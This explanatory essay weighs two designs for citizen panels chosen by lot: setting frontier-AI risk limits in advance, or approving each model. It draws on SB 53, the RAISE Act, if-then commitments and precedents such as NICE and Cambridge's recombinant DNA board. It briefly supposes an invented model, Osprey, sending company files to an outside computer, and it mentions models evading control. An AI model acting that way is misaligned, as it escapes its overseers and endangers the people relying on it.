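# Citizen panels and frontier AI: setting risk limits in advance or approving each model

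## What is decided about a frontier model, and who decides now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on a broad body of data, and people can use it for tasks as different as writing software and explaining chemistry. A handful of companies build these models, and for the most part they also decide how large a model to train, when it is safe enough to use and who gets access to it.

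Some proposals would give part of this authority to a standing panel of citizens chosen by lot, like a jury. The citizens might decide in advance what risk is acceptable and leave others to apply that rule to each model, or they might have to approve each model at every training run, release or other named step. Which job suits a panel depends partly on the decisions to be made. A developer makes a long series of decisions about a model, some of which nobody can reverse.

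### From planned computing power to withdrawal

Osprey, an invented model, starts as a budget. Engineers plan the size of a training run, and the company buys or rents the chips for it, often months ahead. Nobody can yet tell what Osprey will be able to do, but anyone with the plans can calculate how much computing power its training will use, so legislators use that figure to decide whom a law covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. According to AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold.

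Training takes weeks or months and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Staff can save and test copies during training, so they may find a worrying ability before the run ends. From this stage on, the weights can also be stolen. Staff then tune the trained model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones.

Osprey's first users are its developer's own employees, who use it to write code, run experiments and perhaps help build its successor. This use, before or without any public release, is called internal deployment. The public may not know that the model exists. Around the same time, the company may lend the model to outsiders for evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. SB 53 does not count such a loan as deployment.

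Companies often release a model in steps. A few trusted partners, such as security firms, get Osprey first, and then anyone with an account can use it. Alternatively, the company publishes the weights so that people can run Osprey on their own machines. A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it and switch it off. Once the weights are public, anyone who has them can undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

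The developer then updates Osprey with further training, new tools and permission to work unattended for longer. Under SB 53, a "substantially modified" version needs a new public report, but each large developer's own safety framework describes how the company judges what is substantial. The last decision is when to withdraw the model, usually because a cheaper successor has arrived and occasionally because something has gone wrong. A developer that has published the weights can no longer withdraw the model.

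### Thresholds, commitments and panels

A risk threshold is a limit stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or the model evading control. This definition specifies severity, but its only reference to likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material". A risk threshold would also need a number for likelihood. For example, Osprey could be released only if the chance of its contributing to such an incident stayed below one in 100,000 a year.

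Nobody can measure a probability like that directly from a model, so developers mostly use a capability threshold, a limit defined by what a model can do, as a stand-in for the risk. Holden Karnofsky gives an example, which he calls a tripwire, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A model reaches it if it can advise a malicious person, back and forth, until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The tripwire doesn't account for how many such people there are, how many of them would try to use Osprey or whether its safeguards would stop them, all of which affect the risk.

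Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes an if-then commitment as a rule that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and if necessary must delay deployment or development until it does. For the weapons tripwire, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Karnofsky thinks such commitments could appeal to people who disagree about how close the danger is, because those who expect the capability soon would get safeguards soon, and those who expect it never to arrive should have little to do beyond running the tests.

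The tests are the hard part. Ideally an experimenter would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group the equipment alone, and see who produced a weapon. Nobody could run that safely, so Karnofsky works down through substitutes:

- laboratory tasks that copy the hardest steps with a harmless organism
- trials in which a human expert on a chat line plays the part of a future model, to find out where advice helps most
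- plain questions about chemistry and biology, the commonest kind of test when he wrote

If Osprey does badly on the easy tests at the bottom of this list, whose questions are much easier than the real task, it is presumably nowhere near the tripwire, but if it does well, the evaluators learn rather little. The results can also be misleading. A half-hearted tester may fail to draw out an ability the model has, and a model that has memorised similar problems may appear to have an ability it lacks. Some companies therefore leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the model is close to the tripwire.

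The company frameworks that Karnofsky compared in 2024, all since revised, already differed in how much they settled in advance. OpenAI's allowed the company to deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those it rated "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's listed the dangerous capabilities in advance but let the company choose the safeguards for them case by case.

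A sortition panel is a group of citizens, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who hear evidence and deliberate before deciding. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran one in November 2025, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the recruitment. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking part of the country. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those offered four days of their time. A draw, with replacements for dropouts, then selected 40 people. It was weighted because volunteers are not typical, though weighting can do little about the nine in ten people who never replied. Of the volunteers, 49.2% had tertiary education, compared with 44.0% of everyone who answered the questionnaire and 37.5% of the final group.

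### The two designs, applied to Osprey

Suppose first that the panel sets criteria in advance. It meets in the spring, months before Osprey exists, and hears from engineers, biosecurity specialists, companies and critics. It limits each model's yearly chance of contributing to a mass-casualty event, and perhaps accepts a higher chance of smaller accidents if the benefits are large. Officials or technical bodies turn these limits into tripwires, tests and required safeguards. In the autumn, the developer and outside evaluators test Osprey against them. If Osprey passes, the developer releases it; otherwise the developer adds safeguards or waits. The panel never considers Osprey itself, and meets again when the criteria come up for review.

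Under case-by-case sign-off, the panel receives a file on Osprey itself, covering its purpose, test results, safeguards and the points on which the evaluators disagree. The panel questions the developer and then approves, refuses or approves with conditions, such as release to hospitals but not to the general public. The developer may not take the step under review without the panel's approval. The number of reviews depends on which steps the law names. A panel that controls only general release would review Osprey once, while one that also controls the training run, internal deployment and major updates might review it five or six times in a year, with other companies' models in between.

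Mixed designs are possible, with advance criteria for most models and a panel hearing for the rest. So is leaving both jobs to officials.

### Who decides in December 2026

At present the developer makes nearly all of these decisions, under a safety framework it wrote. In the survey EPFL ran before its assembly, 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 50% had little or none.

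California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made the framework a legal duty. The law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). A "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The developer sets its own thresholds and doesn't need permission to release a model. It can also loosen those thresholds if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

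Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while rules made too late may leave people exposed. The state therefore trusts the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, which public bodies then check. The legislature first planned stronger checks, but it removed some requirements to meet opposition, including an independent audit from 2030, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that bring auditing back in another form. They set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and create a registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Later that month, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he ordered state agencies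 to draw up safety plans. The order revives parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

New York has replaced the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with one that closely follows the Californian text. Under the new version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This clause resembles a licence, but the particulars the act lists for the statement are the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, which have nothing to do with whether the model is safe. Registration is already open, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New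 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The two statutes differ mainly in the details below, where the figure for California's penalty comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | since 1 January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services |
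| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing needed in order to operate | none | disclosure statement, every two years or sooner if details change |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

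Illinois has a similar law. John Bailey compares the three states in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He thinks mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework, sets its own criteria for how much systemic risk it will accept, and reports both to the Commission's AI Office.

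Britain has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers and cannot stop a model's release. Its testers can find serious faults, and Karnofsky cites their 2024 demonstration of how easily users could get round models' restrictions.

The US federal government has also chosen voluntary testing. An executive order of June 2026 told officials to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials, rather than the company, therefore set this threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to trusted partners, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking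 Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars reading the order as creating mandatory licensing or preclearance. The public has had little chance to judge the scheme. On 10 September the White House had still not released the testing framework it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

Congress could change this, but its members disagree about how far to go. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws for three years. A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption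 of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another House measure would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. It was among the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee by 17 September, none of which had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Of these proposals, the Senate draft comes closest to requiring approval of each model, but officials would decide instead of a citizen panel.

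No citizen panel chosen by lot is known to have binding power over a frontier model in any country, and neither the California nor the New York statute provides for one. The panels so far have been advisory. The 40 members of the EPFL assembly, for example, made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, and offered them to the authorities and the public "in the hope that they will be well received".

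## The case for citizens setting risk criteria in advance

The case for citizens setting risk criteria in advance starts from a division of labour. Specialists should judge whether Osprey has a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to a mass killing. But whether to accept that chance for the sake of better medicines and cheaper software depends on what people value, and on that question specialists' opinions count for no more than anyone else's.

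Polls cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, and an opinion about speed doesn't give developers a risk limit to test a model against. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that polling offers only broad indicators of how people might judge different proposals. The members of a sortition panel have to answer one question together, after hearing the drawbacks of each answer.

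### A limit that rivals can trust

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued for this kind of body for several years. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for choosing citizens by lot to help govern AI. Before the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, Landemore signed a call for a permanent global citizens' assembly, also chosen by lot. In September 2026 she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a new purpose for such a body, helping rival companies and countries slow down together.

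By then many people inside the industry wanted to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours.

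In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) explain why agreement among chief executives doesn't end the AI race. The American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials use the fear of China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang compare the contests between companies and between countries to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only if they doubt the others will stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, and the usual remedy is an outside enforcer. In Landemore and Tang's comparison,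 the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country gains by racing on.

Whether a company slows down can depend heavily on how much it trusts its rivals. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that a company gets 4 from a shared slowdown, 3 from racing whatever its rivals do, and 0 from slowing down while another company races. If it thinks the probability that all its rivals will hold back is p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it should slow down only if p is above three-quarters. If it has five rivals, each 90% likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The company therefore races, although it would prefer the shared slowdown and thinks each rival is probably honest. Slowing down would make sense only if each rival were more than 94% likely to hold back.

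On this view, the company needs better evidence about its rivals rather than a threat. Landemore and Tang say that this takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators with deep access could do the verifying, but they could not reassure a rival, let alone a rival government, because the companies bring them in and they judge each company against risk thresholds it wrote itself.

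If Osprey's developer had promised to stop when a model could complete nine-tenths of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and a competitor had promised to stop at half, evaluators could truthfully report that both companies were within their limits. The competitor would learn only that Osprey's developer had made a looser promise. In California, the developer could also loosen that promise later. Officials in Beijing would have even less reason to rely on a limit that an American company had written for itself. To be reassuring, a limit would have to be the same for every company, set before the test results came in, and written by people outside the race.

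For that role, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. The argument from trust doesn't by itself require citizens, since an international agency of scientists could also write one limit for everybody. It favours them because a person drawn by lot usually has no shares in a lab and no career in the field, whereas an expert who knows enough to draft the limits may well have worked for one of the companies. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore and Frazier discuss why elected officials and technical experts should not settle AI's purpose and limits alone (Landemore, 2026).

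Nobody has yet convened a global assembly with authority over AI, and doing it well would take years. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests a way to begin sooner. OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose chatbots each reach roughly a billion people a month, would ask their users what AI should do for them and what it should never be allowed to do. Within months, AI models would condense the replies into a draft that shows where regions disagree. People would then debate the draft online with help from AI facilitators, and national and local citizens' assemblies would consider it, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text.

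The result would bind governments roughly as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but a country that ignored it would damage its reputation and might lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. Landemore admits that many of the declaration's signatories violate it daily.

The plan fits poorly with the demand for independence, because the opening consultation would use the companies' own models. Landemore concedes that these are not neutral, citing an investigation by *The Economist* which found that 25 frontier models often had more extreme values than the average person in the countries it compared them with. She offers the quick consultation as a stopgap in case time is short, but a suspicious government would probably wait for the assembly of people. The consultation is also mainly about what AI is for. Its question about what AI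 should never do comes closest to a risk criterion, but an answer such as "never help to make a weapon" does not settle how high a chance of such help is tolerable.

A more serious doubt is whether the race is a stag hunt. Suppose racing on while everyone else holds back is worth 5, and slowing down together is worth 4. A company or country would then break away even if it were certain the others would keep their word, so a trusted witness would make no difference. President Trump's reply to calls for a slowdown suggests he may see the race this way. Hendrix recounts that he told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." But he was talking about keeping a lead over China, and he didn't say what he would do if he could watch China slow down too.

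The doubt is less damaging within one country, where a statute can bind every company at once. A common limit would be useful there whatever incentives the companies faced, because the state could punish companies that broke it. The case for a national panel setting criteria is therefore stronger than the case for a global one, although a national panel would not change the race between countries.

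### Values for citizens, diagnosis for specialists

Xiyue (2026) defines the limits of the panel's job more carefully in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good with limited resources. The essay divides "AI governance" into several kinds of work: stating what society values and how much risk it will bear, diagnosing incidents, choosing emergency responses, and asking afterwards whether the institutions involved behaved legitimately.

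Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to stating values and acceptable risk. This work is about purposes, and slow deliberation is an advantage because nobody is waiting for an answer to a live incident. Diagnosis, by contrast, must be quick and requires specialised knowledge, and the details members would need to see may themselves be dangerous.

Suppose that on a Friday evening engineers notice Osprey sending files to a computer outside the company. They need the activity logs that night to find out what happened, but the logs might show a criminal how to get a model to do the same thing. A panel of forty people from across the country cannot meet before Saturday morning, and some members would reasonably object to being called at such short notice.

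A citizen panel could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. It might allow them to order any model offline for 72 hours without a hearing, require them to publish their reasons within a week, and bar them from reading users' private conversations without a warrant. Xiyue proposes this kind of advance permission so that people don't have to choose, during an emergency, between waiting for a public debate and letting officials act without limits. Afterward, a panel can compare what officials did with what they were allowed to do. If they stayed within the limits and the outcome was still bad, the next panel has a reason to change the limits.

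Xiyue argues that citizens are suited to setting risk criteria in advance, but the essay's main example supports only part of that claim. The 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, chosen by lot, worked through 2019 and 2020 on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions while sharing the burden fairly. The government had already set the target, a cut of at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. The convention is therefore good evidence that citizens can weigh burdens in detail over many months, but weaker evidence that they can do the harder task of choosing the limit, which setting criteria in advance would require.

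The division also depends on specialists carrying the panel's judgement faithfully into tests, where they could smuggle in value judgements of their own.

### When a rule pays for itself

Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, gave the general economic argument for deciding in advance in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, for example by forbidding driving above 55 miles an hour. If they instead adopt a standard that forbids driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterward what was excessive.

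A rule takes more work to write than a standard, since somebody must study the problem and choose the number. A standard takes more work each time it is used, because a driver has to guess what it means, or a company has to pay lawyers to guess, and then a court has to decide what it means in each case. Whether the extra work at the start is worthwhile depends mainly on how often the law will apply. Lawmakers should do the thinking once for frequent and similar conduct, but for rare and varied conduct they would waste effort on situations that never arise.

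Setting criteria in advance is like making a rule, while approving each model is closer to applying a standard, because the panel works out what acceptable risk means for each model as it arrives. The court in Kaplow's analysis usually judges an act after it has happened, whereas the panel would judge a release beforehand. This difference matters for preventing harm, but the effort of repeated decisions adds up in the same way.

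Let F be the extra cost of settling the criteria, s the cost of judging one case afresh, and r the cost of checking one case against the criteria. Over n cases, the panel that judges each afresh costs s × n, and the panel that writes criteria first costs F + r × n. The two totals are equal when

n = F / (s − r).

Suppose, hypothetically, that it costs $2 million to recruit a panel, hold hearings for several weeks and turn the conclusions into thresholds. Checking a model against those criteria then costs $50,000, while a full hearing on one model costs $300,000. The two designs would cost the same after eight cases, at $2.4 million each. After 20 cases, the criteria would have cost $3 million and the separate hearings $6 million. If a law named five or six steps for each model, as it might for Osprey, and each step counted as a case, two models would be enough to pass the break-even point.

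Real cases would be less uniform. Suppose one model in three raises something the criteria don't cover, so the panel has to hold a full hearing after the ordinary check. The average case then costs 150,000 instead of 50,000, the saving per case falls to 150,000, and break-even moves from 8 cases to 14. If five cases in six needed a full hearing, there would be no saving, and the cost of writing the criteria would never be recovered.

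The criteria would also go out of date. If a yearly revision cost 1 million, the savings from the first four ordinary cases each year would go towards paying for it. The case for setting criteria in advance therefore depends on models posing similar dangers and on the criteria lasting long enough to be used. The main dangers that companies test for, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, recur from model to model, but new abilities also keep appearing.

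The formula leaves out what may be the largest benefit of setting limits in advance. Kaplow stresses that people who can find out what the law requires are more likely to obey it. If the limits exist in the spring, Osprey's developer can read them before it commits its computing budget and plan safeguards during training. If the panel instead holds a hearing at the end, the developer finds out what the panel wants only after it has spent the money, when it has a strong incentive to argue.

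The formula also leaves out mistakes. A badly chosen limit wrongly passes or blocks every similar model until somebody changes it, whereas a panel that misjudges one model makes only one mistake. However, Kaplow warns against assuming that rules must be crude. Lawmakers can write a rule with as many conditions as a judge would have considered, but they have to work out the detail at the start, which makes F larger.

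### Lay people who wrote rules for others

The best-known attempt to separate public values from expert judgement in this way comes from medicine. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. Its appraisal committees, composed mainly of clinicians, economists and other specialists, consider drugs one at a time. In 2002 NICE added a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise on recurring moral questions.

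NICE chose the council's members from volunteers, rather than by pure lottery, so that together they roughly reflected the population. It excluded people who worked in the health service or the drug industry. Members served for up to three years and about a third left each year, so the council always had some experienced members.

The council met for a few days at a time to consider a general question rather than rule on particular drugs. It heard witnesses who disagreed, then wrote a report. When asked whether a patient's age should affect a decision, members thought that committees should not value a life more or less because of the person's age, but could take age into account where it affected the likely benefit or risk of a treatment. Other questions concerned very rare diseases and whether severe illness deserved extra weight. NICE drew on the reports in *Social Value Judgements*, the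 guidance it published in 2005 and revised in 2008 for its committees to follow when they appraised drugs. Experts could then apply a principle to many drugs after citizens had debated it once.

NICE kept control of what went into that guidance. Most of the council favoured some exception for people in desperate and immediate danger, even where the cost was higher than NICE would normally accept. NICE declined to adopt a separate "rule of rescue", because the money would come out of other patients' care. NICE also set the cost range above which a treatment needed special justification, which for many years was £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in full health. The council is a precedent for lay people supplying principles, but it never showed that they could set a numerical limit and have it hold.

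NICE's Citizens Council had stopped meeting by the end of the 2010s. NICE later began holding separate public dialogues on chosen topics, which it calls NICE Listens. Its reasons for ending the council are hard to establish, but it may have wanted to get a considered public view when it needed one without the expense of a permanent membership. NICE could end the council without anyone's permission. A panel meant to restrain powerful companies would need a firmer legal basis.

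In Taiwan, citizens' proposals did become law. Fraudsters had been using AI-generated images of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in scam advertisements. According to Tang, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, and from the thousands who volunteered they drew by lottery a group of 447 that matched the country's demographics. The group deliberated in 44 online rooms. Its members wanted platforms to label unsigned advertisements as probable scams and pay for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and they wanted slower connections for services that refused to comply. Some 85% of the group agreed, and a law passed with support from several parties.

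Tang, who helped bring about the exercise, reports that impersonation advertisements on Taiwanese social media had fallen by 94% by 2025, but the figure does not separate the law's effect from that of everything else platforms and police did. The form of the proposals transfers more easily to frontier models. The 447 citizens proposed duties for whole classes of company, so they did not have to review each advertisement. Their subject was easier, however, because the harm was already familiar, whereas a panel on frontier models would have to set limits for accidents that had not happened yet.

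In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The work called for the third of four levels of physical containment. Some scientists feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease, while others thought this was unlikely. After crowded public hearings under the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, the city council asked for a three-month pause on the riskier experiments, and later extended it.

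The city manager then appointed eight residents as the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a physician, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun who worked at a hospital, but nobody who did recombinant DNA research. The manager picked them himself, so they were not a random sample of the city. They were to decide whether the work should go ahead and, if so, on what terms. Through the autumn they questioned scientists from both sides of the debate.

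In January 1977 the board recommended unanimously that the research could proceed under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. Laboratories would have to prepare safety manuals and train their staff, experimenters would have to check the organisms they used, and a city biohazards committee would oversee the work. In February the city council turned the recommendations into an ordinance, which is generally regarded as the first American law on recombinant DNA. The ordinance also banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

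This precedent strongly supports the claim that people without specialist training can deal with a disputed and hypothetical danger. The members had to reason about organisms that nobody had made, using evidence from experts who contradicted each other, and they settled on allowing the work with restrictions instead of banning it or leaving it unrestricted. Biosafety committees at the universities and in the city then applied the board's decision to individual experiments, so the board did not have to reconvene for each one.

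The Cambridge board had an easier job than a panel on frontier models would, for two reasons. Federal scientists had already sorted the experiments by hazard into containment levels, so the residents could start from that scale and ask for something stricter. Frontier developers have capability thresholds, but each company writes its own. The universities could also wait roughly half a year while the board deliberated. Frontier companies would resist waiting far more, unless the panel had finished before their models were ready.

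The federal government began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as scientists came to think the risks were smaller than they had feared. Cambridge was therefore probably more cautious than it needed to be, with modest drawbacks. Biotechnology companies, including Biogen, moved to the city in the 1980s. The settled local rules clearly did not keep them away, but it is hard to tell how much the rules helped, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted the companies anyway.

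## The case for citizens approving each model

Under case-by-case sign-off, the Cambridge residents would have stayed on and voted on each experiment before it began.

Approving each model would resemble the work of a trial jury. A legislature defines murder in general terms, often long before the crime. In England or the United States, the state usually cannot punish a defendant who denies the charge until a group of ordinary people has heard the evidence about that person. The comparison shows that a society can have a written rule, and judges who know it thoroughly, and still want lay people to decide the particular case. It doesn't show that a panel could manage without criteria, because jurors apply law that others wrote.

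### Agreeing to a limit and agreeing to a danger

Suppose the spring panel accepted a yearly chance of one in 100,000 that a model would contribute to a mass killing. In the autumn, evaluators find Osprey just inside the limit, but the danger is now specific. Osprey can give a biology graduate useful help with growing a dangerous virus, though its safeguards stop nearly everyone who asks. A member who voted for the limit might well refuse the model without having changed any of their values, because in the spring they were picturing a different danger, or none in particular.

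The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that people often agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. They agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Similarly, legislators may set up a regulator and agree only that its rules should be "reasonable" or leave "a margin of safety". People who took no part in that agreement then decide what it means. This problem is smaller with a limit as definite as one in 100,000, but somebody still has to decide what counts as contributing to a killing.

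Sunstein was more interested in the opposite pattern, in which people who cannot agree on a principle agree about a case. One person wants to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, another because the ecosystem needs it, and a third because it might yield a medicine, so all three can vote to protect it. Stephen Breyer, who helped write the US federal sentencing guidelines, ran into the same difficulty with principles. He explained that the commission relied on past practice because there were good arguments on opposing sides about what each crime deserved.

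A panel on frontier models could easily get stuck in the same way. One member might think no chance of an engineered pandemic is tolerable, while another would weigh it against the lives that new drugs might save. They could argue at length about the general limit and still agree that hospitals should have Osprey and the general public should not. Approving each model may therefore work where a vote on criteria would end in deadlock, or in a compromise number that no member believes in. But Sunstein argues that people can also agree on specific rules without a shared theory, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. The same two members might agree on a rule that only hospitals may use models with Osprey's abilities, so the argument mainly favours concrete questions over abstract ones.

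The word "consent" is harder to justify. A patient who consents to an operation accepts a risk to her own body, whereas forty panel members would accept a risk that falls mostly on people outside the panel. Critics of the AI companies usually mean everyone's consent. A columnist in the South African Daily Maverick complains that nobody held a referendum on deploying these systems, and Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of human-level general AI at all. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* argues that not everybody can take part in every decision, but choosing members by lot lets the responsibility rotate. This is only a partial answer, because twenty reviews a year with forty new members each would involve only 800 people.

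Forty people who have studied Osprey's file are probably better evidence of what the public would accept about Osprey than forty people who voted on a limit before it existed. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by having one panel set a limit, showing a matched panel the files of several real models, and counting how often the second panel's verdicts differed from what the limit implied. If they rarely differed, the argument from specific consent would lose most of its force.

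### What a single limit leaves out

Suppose evaluators put Osprey's yearly chance of contributing to a mass killing at one in 200,000, half the limit, so it passes. Last year's model does nearly everything Osprey does, with a risk of one in two million. A panel reviewing Osprey would ask what the public gets in return for ten times the risk. Now suppose a rival model, Heron, has a risk of one in 50,000 and fails, but could take months off the search for a vaccine during an epidemic. The panel could let a few named laboratories use Heron until the epidemic ends. A limit on risk alone would wrongly approve Osprey and wrongly bar Heron even from this limited use.

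Lawyers have long complained that rules are too crude for the variety of human affairs, and the death penalty is one of Sunstein's main examples. In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down the existing death-penalty laws, largely because juries with almost no guidance had imposed the sentence erratically. North Carolina responded by making the death penalty automatic for first-degree murder. In 1976 the court rejected that law because it gave the jury no chance to consider the particular offender, but it allowed laws that guided juries without dictating the result.

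That reasoning rests on respect for the person on trial, and a company has a much weaker claim to individual treatment for its product. The case for reviewing each model therefore has to be that it leads to better decisions. Kaplow would answer by writing a better rule, such as one that refuses any model if an older one can do the same work at a tenth of the risk. The spring panel could also have written an exception for epidemics, which are foreseeable. Hearings are worth holding for cases nobody thought of in the spring, and there may be many such cases because models keep gaining abilities.

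Approving models one at a time can also hide their combined risk. If 50 models each carry a risk of one in 100,000 a year, the combined risk is about one in 2,000 a year. A panel could reasonably accept each model without noticing that it would have rejected the total. A limit on total risk, set in advance, addresses this better than hearings on individual models.

### The power to refuse

In 1670 a London jury refused to convict William Penn, the Quaker who later founded Pennsylvania, of preaching to an unlawful assembly. The court locked the jurors up without food and then fined them. One of them, Edward Bushell, went to prison instead of paying, and the chief justice who heard his challenge ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict. If the jury's verdict had been only advisory, the court would almost certainly have convicted Penn.

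A company also has more reason to listen to a panel that can block a release than to one that can only advise. Suppose a panel wants Osprey's developer to add a safeguard that would cost $20 million, including the delay. If the panel can only advise, the developer might lose $5 million through bad publicity by ignoring it, so it doesn't add the safeguard. If the developer needs the panel's approval to release Osprey, and the release would earn $300 million, it adds the safeguard. These figures are invented, but not releasing a model is likely to cost a developer far more than ignoring advice.

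Requiring approval also shifts the burden of producing evidence to the developer. In California, the state must discover that a developer broke its own framework before it can seek a penalty, and the largest penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue. If a panel must approve each model, a developer that leaves out an unfavorable test result risks being denied approval. The panel can also respond when the developer argues that the criteria were never meant for a model like Osprey, whereas a panel that wrote its criteria in the spring would have disbanded months earlier.

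Most of these arguments support a veto regardless of who holds it. A government agency could refuse Osprey just as well, and research ethics boards can already refuse studies on people. The main advantage of citizens is that they have no career in the industry or the agency to protect. But the forty panel members would be under heavy pressure, and may find it very hard to say no once the company has spent its money and told customers to expect Osprey next week. Courts limit what the parties can say to jurors outside the courtroom, and a panel with this much power would need similar protection from companies and campaigners.

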